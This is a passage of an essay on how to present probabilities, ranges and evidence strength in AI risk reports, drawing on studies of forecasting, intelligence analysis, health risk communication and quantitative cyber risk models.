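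A farm manager who only wants workers to take precautions might reasonably choose the graphic. But whether workers comply doesn't show whether they understood the risk. Someone who reads that the risk is 2% and decides the precaution isn't worth the time may have understood the message perfectly. The rescue experiment didn't measure comprehension either, because there was no correct level of support for the raid.

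### People who produce the numbers

Friedman and colleagues found a problem with numbers that affected the people making the estimates. In their second experiment, 208 officials and 1,561 online participants answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases.

The researchers scored the answers with the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probabilities:

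Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Always answering 50% guarantees a score of 0.25. To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers first converted everyone's answers to the same seven levels.

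As predicted, using numbers made estimates less accurate. Average errors were 14% larger among officials and 11% larger online. There were two competing predictions about certainty. Analysts might hedge more when a number exposes them to blame, or they might become more certain because a list of phrases no longer limits them. They became more certain, with officials' answers averaging 26 percentage points away from 50% when they used numbers and 19 points away when they used words. This extra certainty accounted for the loss of accuracy.

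Words and numbers are hard to score on the same scale because people may not use the phrases as instructed. On the researchers' list, for example, "remote" covered anything up to 14%, but some participants may have used it only for much smaller chances. With other ways of converting the phrases to numbers, the officials' disadvantage from using numbers shrank to between 6% and 8%. That disadvantage was also concentrated among the worst estimators, and participants who scored better than the median showed no clear difference between words and numbers. Friedman and colleagues conclude that their results favour numbers on the whole, as long as nobody claims that the extra precision has no drawbacks. They think training could probably reduce the overconfidence.

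*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) makes the need for training look greater. It covers 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who took similar surveys at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time (57% elsewhere in the article). When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

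Officials were still overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time. Words may reduce overconfidence slightly, but they also make it harder to detect, because a reader who learns that an "almost certain" event didn't happen can't tell how wrong the author was.

Officials also tended to overestimate the probability of whatever statement they were asked about. In one test, half of them estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. Estimates from an AI survey could be inflated in the same way if the organisers ask only how likely a disaster is. They could easily check by asking half the panel how likely it is that no disaster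 occurs.

These were quick survey answers, and an official would presumably take more care over a real report. In an earlier study of Canadian intelligence reports, the 1,514 forecasts were, if anything, underconfident. Those reports had gone through an organisation's normal procedures, which Friedman suggests may correct individuals' overconfidence or even overcorrect it. The 2017 and 2025 studies are also not fully independent, since both appear to include the same class from the US National War College.

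It isn't known whether AI specialists are as overconfident about AI as these officials were about world affairs, but it would be rash to assume that they aren't. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't read it. That is still worse than answering 50% every time, so two minutes of reading is clearly not enough, but adding a similar passage to a report would take little effort.

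### How much a word throws away

In a 2018 study, Friedman and colleagues answered Lowenthal's question about the difference between 6 in 10 and 7 in 10, at least for short-term forecasts. They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament. From 2011 to 2015, the project recruited volunteers to answer questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

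The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a band, as if the forecaster had used a word instead of a number, and measured how much worse the Brier score became. With three equal bands, for example, they changed every forecast above 67% to 83.3%. If rounding raised the average Brier score from 0.160 to 0.200, they counted that as a 25% loss. If the extra detail in the original forecasts had been meaningless, rounding would not have made the scores worse.

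| Forecasters | Seven official US bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2%) | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Using the official US list of probability terms reduces the average forecaster's accuracy by less than 1%, which is a small loss if readers find words easier than numbers. A scale of low, medium and high reduces accuracy much more, and a bare "we assess that", which means only that something is more likely than not, reduces it further still. Many AI reports summarize their risks on a scale of about three levels.

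Superforecasters' losses were so large because their errors were tiny to begin with. They were often nearly certain and nearly always right. A forecast of 1% for something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0001. Rounding it to 16.7%, the middle of the lowest of three bands, raises the score to 0.028, nearly 280 times as large. With three bands, the median loss for superforecasters was 55%, which is smaller than the average.

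For rare disasters, replacing a number with a word can also lose more than the table implies. Rounding 1% to 3%, the middle of the US band for "remote", barely changes the Brier score. But if the disaster would cost £10 billion, the rounding raises the expected damage from £100 million to £300 million, which makes a £200 million safeguard look like good value instead of too expensive.

Friedman and colleagues found that forecasters' ability to make fine distinctions between probabilities had little to do with education or skill with numbers. Practice, teamwork and an hour's training mattered more, which is encouraging for organisations whose experts say they aren't numbers people. The main reason to doubt that forecasters can make such fine distinctions about AI risk is the longer time horizon. Forecasters in the tournament made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question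 closed, while many AI risk estimates cover years or decades. A forecaster who can usefully tell 60% from 70% over eleven weeks may not be able to do so for 2040.

### What a range does to trust and understanding

Scientists and officials often worry that they will lose the public's trust if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth experiment on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

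In one experiment, participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. One group saw only this figure, a second also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third also read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Similar texts covered tigers in India and the rise in global temperature. Both the range and the verbal statement made people see the figure as less certain, but only the verbal statement clearly reduced their trust in it.

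Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the figure fell by 0.21 with the verbal statement and barely changed with the range. Results were similar for immigration, a topic on which opinions differ strongly. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers of a real article saw the unemployment rate in one of three forms: alone, as "an estimated 3.9%", or with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain and had no detectable effect on trust.

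Authors therefore don't need to leave out ranges to keep readers' trust, at least for figures like these. They probably shouldn't rely on "estimated" or "around" to convey uncertainty, because in the online experiments, readers who saw only one of those words thought the figure was just as certain as readers who saw no qualification did.

The comparison between ranges and words is not entirely fair, however, because the range showed how far off the figure might be and "somewhat higher or lower" didn't. Readers may have been reacting to the vagueness of the phrase rather than to the use of words. A fall in trust also isn't always a failure. As van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge, someone who had assumed that the government counts every unemployed person could reasonably trust the figure a little less after learning otherwise.

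A more serious problem is that readers hardly noticed how wide the range was. Halving or doubling its width didn't significantly change how uncertain they thought the figure was. Without something to compare it with, they may not have known whether 71,000 people either way was a lot. The wording can't have helped, because it presented the two ends as a minimum and a maximum. They were the limits of a 95% interval, so the true figure could be outside them. EFSA tells its scientists to avoid giving ranges like this without a stated probability.

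These experiments also dealt with present-day facts that someone could in principle count. A range around the probability of an AI disaster expresses disagreement or doubt about something that may never happen, and readers could well trust it less.

People can trust a range without understanding it. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with members of the public, one in the United States and one in Norway. Participants read a summary of a real study on whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching COVID-19. Only some versions of the summary gave a margin of error around the result. Participants then chose which of four statements best matched the information, one of which was that glasses might reduce the risk a little but could reduce it a lot.

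When the summary gave the margin of error, 21% to 36% of each American group chose correctly, depending on how the rest of the summary was worded. No more than 4% did when the margin was left out. The Norwegian figures were almost the same. This large improvement is not very surprising, because people who hadn't seen the margin had little to base the right answer on. More importantly, about two-thirds or more of those who did see it still got the question wrong. Holst and colleagues had revised the summaries several times after testing them on readers, so most AI reports would probably do no better with the general public.

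Ministers and board members may do better than an online panel, but it would be unwise to rely on that. It is safer to give the range, state how likely the true value is to fall inside it, and explain what each end would mean. For example, if an attack on hospitals would cost between £20 million and £200 million, the report could add that the health ministry could pay the lower sum from its reserves but would need emergency funding for the higher one. The glasses trials didn't test such explanations, so their effect on understanding still needs checking.

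## How many numbers a decision needs

Whether a range is narrow enough depends on the decision. A risk estimate of 1% to 10% may be all a minister needs for one choice and far too vague for another. Meteorologists have long used a simple formula, the cost-loss rule, to work out when a forecast justifies paying for protection:

act if probability × avoidable loss > cost

The avoidable loss is the part of the damage that the action would prevent. Suppose a safeguard against AI-assisted attacks on a payment system costs $20 million a year. An attack would cause $1 billion in damage, and the safeguard would halve that, so the avoidable loss is $500 million. Dividing $20 million by $500 million gives a break-even probability of 4% a year. If the probability of an attack is higher than that, the safeguard saves more than it costs on average.

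If the experts' range is 6% to 15%, the minister can buy the safeguard, because it prevents more damage than it costs at every value in the range. Months of work to narrow the range to 9–11% would not change the decision. A range of 1% to 10% is too wide to decide. At 1% the safeguard prevents an average of $5 million of damage a year, a quarter of its cost, and at 10% it prevents $50 million, two and a half times its cost.

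In that case a better estimate may be worth paying for. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, and a study could find out which. Buying the safeguard now saves an average of $7.5 million in the first year, after its cost. If the minister instead waits for the study and buys only if the figure is 10%, there is a 50% chance of saving $30 million, an average of $15 million. The study is therefore worth up to $7.5 million if it finishes before the minister has to choose.

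The rule considers only average losses, so a government that would struggle to recover from a $1 billion loss might sensibly buy the safeguard even at a probability of 3%. The rule also requires an estimate of how much the safeguard helps, which may be the least certain number. If the safeguard prevents only a fifth of the damage, the break-even probability rises to 10%, which falls inside the range of 6% to 15%, so the range no longer settles whether to buy.

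Over-quantification means giving more figures, or more digits, than the decision needs or the evidence supports. A minister whose break-even probability is 4% gains nothing from reading 8.3% instead of "about 8%", even if the evidence justifies the extra digit. But the same digit could matter to another reader, such as an insurer whose break-even probability is 8.2%. Authors can't tell which details are unnecessary unless they know what their readers have to decide.

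### What goes into the cyber risk models, and what comes out

This test suits the cyber risk models that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, which rest on thousands of estimates. The team listed kinds of attacker, target and attack that could combine into 560 scenarios, and modelled nine of them, ranging from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a major state. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the general method.

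One scenario involves ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Gangs of about ten people use it against small and medium-sized businesses. The team first estimated the damage without AI, using crime statistics and past cases:

10 gangs × 200 attacks each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million per success = about $102 million a year

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances that a gang completes each step, such as getting into the network and copying the data. As a check, the team worked out that each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms and judged this plausible.

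Murray and colleagues linked their ransomware scenario to AI ability by picking five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two benchmarks of 40 hacking tasks. The scenario has ten factors that AI might change. Experts estimated every factor for five AI systems, each able to complete a harder task than the last, which made 50 estimates per expert. Each estimate had four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth was between them. Nine experts doing this twice would produce 3,600 numbers for one scenario. The team had to approach 43 experts to find nine who would take part, and for the other eight scenarios it used a language model playing five different experts.

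To combine the estimates, a computer drew values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times for each of nine scenarios at three levels of AI capability: little or no AI, the best AI of late 2025, and AI that can complete every task in the benchmarks. This produced 27 distributions of annual damage.

An appendix gives 120 figures for the ransomware scenario alone, covering the two levels with AI. They come from the simulated experts.

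| What the figures describe | Number of figures | Who might use them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at each of 12 steps | 72 | Security companies deciding which defences to improve |
| Number of gangs, attempts per gang and damage per attack | 24 | Experts checking the assumptions |
| Chance that a whole attack succeeds | 6 | Experts comparing the result with crime data |
| Annual damage from ransoms, recovery and both together | 18 | Officials deciding what to fund |

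Twelve of the 72 numbers are 1, because the team assumed that the gangs always complete the first two steps. The most likely annual damage with the AI of late 2025 is given as $103,297,672.4354, and the middle 90% of the simulated totals run from $8,803,585.3608 to $1,748,881,431.3670. These figures are stated to a hundredth of a cent, although the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom and running the same simulation again would change most of the digits. An official would learn just as much from "about $100 million, but possibly as little as $9 million or as much as $1.7 billion".

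Even the rounded figures are enough to settle some choices, though not others. Suppose several governments could cut this damage by a fifth by helping small businesses keep offline backups. If the programme cost $1 million a year, it would pay for itself once the damage exceeded $5 million, which it does in more than 95% of the simulations. If it cost $20 million, the damage would have to exceed $100 million, and the range runs from well below that to well above it, so the figures don't settle whether the programme would pay for itself.

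Applying the cost-loss rule here requires the mean damage, which the table leaves out. The mean is probably well above the most likely value, since the worst 5% of the simulated totals alone contribute at least $87 million to it. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that damage will exceed a given amount, which is also missing from the table.

The source of the estimates also matters far more than their precision. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase ransomware damage were much higher than the simulated experts', in some cases over ten times as high. Murray and colleagues think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first. That is reasonable, although simulated experts can distort comparisons too. In two of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the damage. The team attributes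 this partly to the language model's tendency to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the mean.

Human reviewers provide some protection against errors. Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and reviewers might miss subtler errors.

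Breaking an attack into steps makes each question easier to answer and shows where better defences would help most, but the team acknowledges that it can also make the total less accurate. An expert estimating how often gangs get into a network can draw on experience of break-ins by any route, while a model that lists particular routes will miss some. Errors also multiply, so overstating each of ten probabilities by 10% makes their product about 2.6 times too high.

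An official could manage with far fewer numbers: the mean damage at each of the three levels of AI and a range around each mean, along with a sentence on who made the estimates. Murray and colleagues do put the 120 figures in their last appendix, and their executive summary gives no damage totals. The step-by-step figures help experts find where they disagree, but the four decimal places aren't useful.

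### Experiments on giving people less

Experiments in health care suggest that leaving out less important figures can improve choices. In *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (2007), Ellen Peters and colleagues asked adults to compare hospitals using data on cost and quality. People who saw only the most relevant measures understood them better and were more likely to choose the better hospital. Making the measures easier to interpret also helped, particularly for people less comfortable with numbers.

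Brian Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2010) found something similar in *A Demonstration of "Less Can Be More" in Risk Graphics*. Women imagined having breast cancer and looked at diagrams of the effects of different treatments. Some diagrams showed several outcomes, including death from other causes, while simpler ones showed only survival. Women who saw the simpler diagrams were more accurate about their chance of survival with combined treatment.

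These results probably apply, at least in part, to officials reading about AI, since busy readers of any report have to find the important number among the others. But the researchers knew in advance which figures mattered and could check whether people used them. An AI developer shortening its own risk report has to decide which figures matter, and may prefer to drop the awkward ones. This is another reason to layer a report, so that figures left out of the summary still appear in the body.

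### Saying how strong the evidence is

An indication of how much to trust a report's figures may be worth keeping, even if it looks unnecessary. In 2009 Roger Flage and Terje Aven, a risk scientist at the University of Stavanger in Norway, proposed rating the knowledge behind a probability as strong, moderate or weak. The knowledge is weak if any one of these is true: the analysts had to simplify heavily, they lacked reliable data, experts disagreed, or there was no good model of how the harm would happen. By that test, the knowledge behind nearly every estimate of harm from future AI would be weak.

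*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* recommends ratings like these for AI and explains how to read a range of probabilities alongside them. An evaluator who puts the chance of a false answer at 25% to 50% thinks it at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and no more likely than one head in one toss. A weak rating may reflect a lack of data rather than poor work. In the paper's review of fairness tests of AI hiring tools, however, 75% of the results came with no indication of how much they might vary.

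A single rating can still hide what a decision-maker needs to know. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that intelligence agencies use the word "confidence" for several different things. They would have analysts report three of them separately:

- **Reliability of the evidence:** how far the estimate rests on facts about the case instead of the analyst's prior assumptions.
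- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how much competent people could disagree about the right estimate.
- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much the estimate might change with further study in the time available.

Two presidential decisions show why this could matter. In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush that a building in the Syrian desert was certainly part of a weapons programme. But his analysts couldn't find the other parts of the programme, so he gave this judgement only "low confidence". Bush decided not to bomb the site. The reactor there was years from producing material for a weapon, and the agencies could learn more meanwhile.

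President Barack Obama faced the opposite situation in 2011, when the CIA thought Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. Morell said the agency's mistakes over Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Months of further work had not identified the people inside, and each week of delay made them more likely to notice the surveillance or leave. Obama ordered the raid. By Friedman and Zeckhauser's account, the analysts were surer about the Syrian reactor than about bin Laden, yet Bush waited and Obama acted. Both stories come largely from the memoirs of CIA officials, who may remember their advice as clearer than it was.

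Friedman and Zeckhauser then tested whether officials notice these distinctions. They gave 223 national security officials at the US National War College three invented decisions, including a hostage rescue. The officials read a probability, such as 60% or 75%, and one sentence covering the three points in the list above. The researchers varied each point at random and asked the officials to rate their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows average agreement with the statement that decision-makers should gather more information first.

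| | Estimate could change with more study | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement among analysts | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

The officials were most willing to act when the analysts agreed and more study was unlikely to help. Each of the three points affected at least two of the officials' four ratings, although the effect of reliable evidence on support for the action narrowly missed statistical significance. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated each one on all three points. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and their ratings differed from question to question in consistent ways.

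Readers in these experiments could use the distinctions, but the invented cases had no right answer, so the experiments don't show that readers decide better as a result. Most decision theorists would say that the reliability of the evidence shouldn't affect a bet that someone has to place today, so a 5% chance should be treated the same whether it comes from extensive evidence or a hunch. Responsiveness to new information should be considered, because it determines whether the study in the payment system example would be worth buying.

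In two sentences, an AI report could give a probability, the range of estimates, the strength of the evidence and what might change the estimate. A panel might put the chance of a serious attack on hospitals at 10%, with members' estimates ranging from 3% to 25%. It could add that the evidence is weak because few similar attacks have happened, and that a security exercise in March could change the estimate substantially. A minister who can wait until April would then have a good reason to delay the decision.

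### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely at all on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics. AI has never caused an extinction, and nobody has a tested theory of how it would. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard them as little more than guesses expressed as numbers.

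Some argue that a forecaster's success on short-term questions about more ordinary events is little evidence that they can distinguish a 1% risk of extinction from a 0.01% risk. Estimates of extinction risk vary. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

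Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can examine, and that a number nobody can check doesn't provide one. They prefer policies that are worthwhile even if the risk of extinction is negligible.

One reply is that an estimate needs to be only as reliable as the decision requires. Suppose a one-off $10 billion safeguard would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, the avoidable loss is $800 trillion, and the safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above about 1 in 80,000. Both medians in the tournament are hundreds of times higher than that, so a government could use either and reach the same decision. A government that rejects both still has to decide, and if it turns the safeguard down because of its cost, it is treating the risk as lower than 1 in 80,000.

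But when the loss is that large, the same reasoning would justify acting on almost any disaster scenario and adopting almost any proposed remedy. The estimate that the safeguard cuts the risk by a tenth is no better supported than the estimate of the risk itself. If the safeguard might instead make things worse, for example by moving the research somewhere with weaker precautions, the calculation could favor rejecting it.

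Friedman and Zeckhauser's distinctions help explain why both sides have a point. Their examples of highly subjective questions include the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030. The evidence is weak and opinions differ widely, but more study is unlikely to change anyone's mind in time. If the same is true of extinction, weak evidence is a poor reason to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser also say that reliable evidence matters most when a policy imposes burdens on people, which resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument.

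Estimating smaller steps is more promising. Murray and colleagues cite work on how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI increased by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza. Researchers could measure the students' success in a trial, but the other steps towards an epidemic would still depend on judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that an extinction probability on its own shouldn't justify expensive restrictions. It may still justify funding research or monitoring, where a mistake would do much less harm.

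### Forecasts inside government

Officials may ignore even good estimates. In a US intelligence tournament, the Good Judgment Project's trained forecasters beat professional analysts by 30%, but *Forecasting in Policymaking* (Spokojny, 2022) cites a study which found that policymakers essentially ignored the forecasts. Spokojny doubts that publishing more forecasts will help, because officials can pick the ones that suit them. Among other alternatives, he proposes forecasting the results of each policy option and comparing them with doing nothing. This would give an estimate of the avoidable loss, which the cost-loss rule needs. However, he admits that nobody has rigorously studied how well such forecasts work and that officials might resent the interference.

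*Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, by a former senior adviser at the UK Treasury, describes ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. A minister's private office would probably send back a bare percentage in a briefing as too technical, and a minister who did receive it might not know what to do with it. Senior officials often don't yet know which risks to ask about, so a precise answer to someone else's question is of little use to them. In the adviser's experience, numbers help most earlier on, when two people in a meeting discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart and have to explain why. The adviser now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which holds workshops for governments, and complains that funders prefer platforms and research. The adviser therefore has an obvious interest in the argument, though the description of a minister's office could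 still be accurate.

The non-profit Czech Priorities tried to avoid these problems by first asking officials what they needed. It prepared forecasts on 15 topics, with two to four predictions on each, mostly for Czech ministries and other public bodies. On average, about 100 forecasters discussed each topic for three weeks, and the ministry or other partner then received a written report.

The best example of a forecast that officials used comes from 2022, when the forecasters estimated how many people would flee to the Czech Republic after Russia invaded Ukraine. Czech Priorities turned the result into two scenarios, of 300,000 and 500,000 arrivals, and several ministries used the resulting study to plan housing, schooling and help with jobs. According to Czech Priorities, widely quoted estimates at the time were in the tens of thousands, and over 430,000 people had arrived by the end of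 the year. Two round numbers were enough because the ministries had to prepare for large numbers of people in either scenario.

Other forecasts had less effect. Officials rarely used a forecast when its topic was only generally useful to their ministry. Forecasts worked better when they fed into analysis already under way, and when the team met officials afterwards to plan how to use them. Having respected experts' names on a report made little difference to the officials who had commissioned it, but it helped them persuade other departments.

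These are the organisation's own preliminary findings, from before the tournament ended, and there was no comparison group of ministries without forecasts. The predictions most likely to affect a decision were often about very specific indicators, which took a lot of research and put many forecasters off. Over six months, the number of weekly participants fell from about 160 to 40. Czech Priorities planned to use short, attractive questions to find good forecasters and then give the ministries' questions to a smaller group of them.

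## Giving a figure something to be compared with

Suppose a health minister reads in an AI report that the risk of a serious cyberattack on hospitals is now 3%. Even if experts estimated it carefully, the minister can't tell whether 3% is a lot. The figure could cover this year or the rest of the century. It could be double last year's estimate or half of it, and the risk might already have been 2.9% before attackers had any help from AI.

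A reference point is a known quantity that lets a reader judge a figure by comparison. The table lists six that could help the minister, all with invented numbers.

| Reference point | What the report could add |
|---|---|
| Time period and denominator | The 3% is the chance, each year, of an attack that closes at least five of the country's 200 hospitals |
| Base rate | One attack of that size has happened in the past 50 years, which is 2% a year |
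| Risk without AI | The panel would put the chance at 2% a year if attackers had no AI |
| Previous value | Last year the same panel's estimate was 2.5% |
| Human performance | An AI agent broke into a copy of a hospital network in 3 of 10 attempts, and professional testers did so in 6 of 10 |
| Action threshold | The ministry has agreed to pay for backup systems if the risk goes above 2.5% |

Few decisions need all six. If the minister only has to decide whether to pay for the backup systems, the time period and the action threshold are enough. To find out whether AI is increasing the risk, the minister needs an estimate of the risk without AI. A comparison with last year's estimate would not show this, because the risk may have risen for other reasons, such as hospitals putting more of their equipment online.

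The base rate and the risk without AI are both 2% in the table, but they are different things. The base rate comes from a count of just one past event, which is a weak guide because a true rate of 0.5% or 5% a year could easily have produced the same count. The risk without AI is a judgement about how likely the event would be in the coming year if AI didn't exist.

Human performance is the hardest of the six to interpret. An agent half as good as a professional may sound reassuring, but it could still raise the risk a great deal if it is cheap and available to thousands of people who could not break into the network themselves. The comparison also depends on which humans took the test, because the same agent would look much better against medical students than against security professionals.

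### Over what period, and out of how many

A 3% chance each year comes to about 26% over ten years if the risk stays the same, because the chance of ten years without an attack is 0.97^10, or about 74%. The denominator, the group or set of occasions that a percentage is a share of, matters just as much. If 3% were the chance for each of the 200 hospitals, the minister should expect about six closures a year.

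When a report doesn't say what a percentage is a percentage of, readers tend to supply their own denominator. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of doctors telling patients that an antidepressant carries a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The doctors meant that 30–50% of patients would have one, but some patients may think they will have trouble in 30% of their own sexual encounters. The paper, a consensus among fourteen researchers on how to write for patients, advises defining the group and the period every time.

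Readers can misinterpret AI safety test results in the same way. If a model complies with 3% of malicious requests, a board member might conclude that it stops 97% of malicious users. But a user who tries 100 versions of a request would succeed at least once about 95% of the time, assuming each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success. The report should therefore specify that the 3% applies to single requests and, ideally, include the success rate for repeated attempts.

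The choice of period can also hide how much people agree. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project with 22 people who held opposing views on AI. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. For a set of bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, their estimates were 40% and 30%.

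That set included outcomes other than extinction, so the longer period doesn't explain all of the convergence. Still, an official who saw only the figures for 2100 would think the sceptics considered AI nearly harmless, when much of the disagreement was about timing.

### When AI doubles a risk

"AI doubles the risk" can describe a trivial change or a disaster. There are two ways to measure the change:

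relative risk = new risk ÷ old risk

absolute increase = new risk − old risk

| | Rare harm | Common harm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk per person without AI | 1 in a million | 10% |
| Yearly risk per person with AI | 2 in a million | 20% |
| Relative risk | 2 | 2 |
| Absolute increase | 1 in a million | 10 percentage points |
| Extra people harmed each year in a country of 50 million | 50 | 5 million |

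Percentages make the confusion worse. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a risk that rises from 3% to 4.5%. An author can correctly call this a 50% increase or an increase of 1.5 percentage points, but a hurried reader could take "a 50% increase" to mean that the risk is now 53%.

Their paper belongs to Making Numbers Meaningful, a set of reviews covering 316 articles on how to present probabilities in health. Another of the reviews, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), found strong evidence that people see an effect as larger when they read it as a relative difference. A drug that reduces the chance of problems by 50% seems more effective than one that reduces it from 30% to 15%, although they could be the same drug. "Strong"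 is the reviewers' grade for consistent results from credible studies, and here it rests on only two results. The review also found moderate to strong evidence that relative differences have more effect on what people intend to do.

An author can change the reader's reaction even with absolute figures. Benda and colleagues found moderate evidence that people worry less about "3 more people in 100, on top of 10 in 100" than about "13 in 100, compared with 10 in 100". A developer that wanted to play down its model's effect on the hospital risk could therefore write that AI adds one percentage point to an existing risk of 2%, while a campaigner could write that AI raises the risk by half. Both would be accurate, and the minister can work out either version if the report gives the two full figures, 2% without AI and 3% with it.

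The relative figure is worth including too, because researchers can sometimes measure a ratio when they can't measure the underlying risk. A trial might find that attackers with AI succeed 1.5 times as often as attackers without it, even if nobody knows how many attacks to expect. Another team with a better estimate of the number of attacks could reuse that ratio. But a minister can't decide how much to spend from the ratio alone, and if the starting risk is a guess, the writers should say so.

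### "1 in 5" or "20%"

People generally see a risk as larger, or feel more concerned about it, when it is written as "1 in X". Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) found this in 16 of the 22 results they counted in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, and they grade the evidence as strong. Some people advise writing "1 in 5" instead of "20%" because readers can picture five people more easily than a percentage, but the experiments give this advice little support.

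The evidence on "20 in 100" is less clear. Ancker and colleagues found six comparisons of that form with a percentage. Five showed no difference, and the sixth also compared a table with text, so the layout may explain its result. But in an experiment described in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, the same risk seemed 11 points higher as "x in 100" than as a percentage, 13 points higher as "x in 1000" and 30 points higher as "1 in x". Ancker and colleagues also found that risks seem larger as "1 in X" than as a percentage.

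A format that makes a risk seem larger isn't necessarily misleading. The more practical objection to "1 in X" is that it makes it harder to tell which of two risks is greater (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025, *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*). A reader comparing 1 in 25 with 1 in 40 has to remember that the bigger number means the smaller risk. Trevena and colleagues advise against the format for every purpose.

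The choice between "20%" and "20 in 100" matters less. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that people work out differences between risks more easily with figures like "20 in 100" than with percentages. In one large study, though, people answered questions about differences better with percentages. Either format works if the author uses it throughout and keeps the denominator the same. For very small risks, "2 in a million and 40 in a million" is easier to compare than "1 in 500,000 and 1 in 25,000".

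In a large study, people remembered a cancer risk best when it was given as a whole number, and worse with each added decimal place, up to three (cited in Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*).

All of this research is about health, and Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker excluded studies of professional audiences. Officials who work with figures may be less affected by the format, and nobody seems to have tested whether format affects how people judge AI risks in the way it affects how they judge side effects. Still, keeping one format and one denominator has no downside, so the advice doesn't need much evidence.

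### Examples of rare events

People find it harder to estimate a small probability than to read one. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's estimates of the chance of human extinction fell by orders of magnitude when the question included examples of rare events. A fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, for example, is two orders of magnitude.

One explanation is that people who rarely use small probabilities write 1% to mean "almost certainly not". Seeing the odds of something like a lightning strike may remind them that they can give much smaller numbers. Another explanation is that a list of very rare events lowers their answers, a bias psychologists call anchoring. Researchers could test this by giving another group examples of fairly likely events and seeing whether the estimates went up. Until someone separates the two explanations, there is no good reason to treat either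 the higher or the lower figure as what the public really believes.

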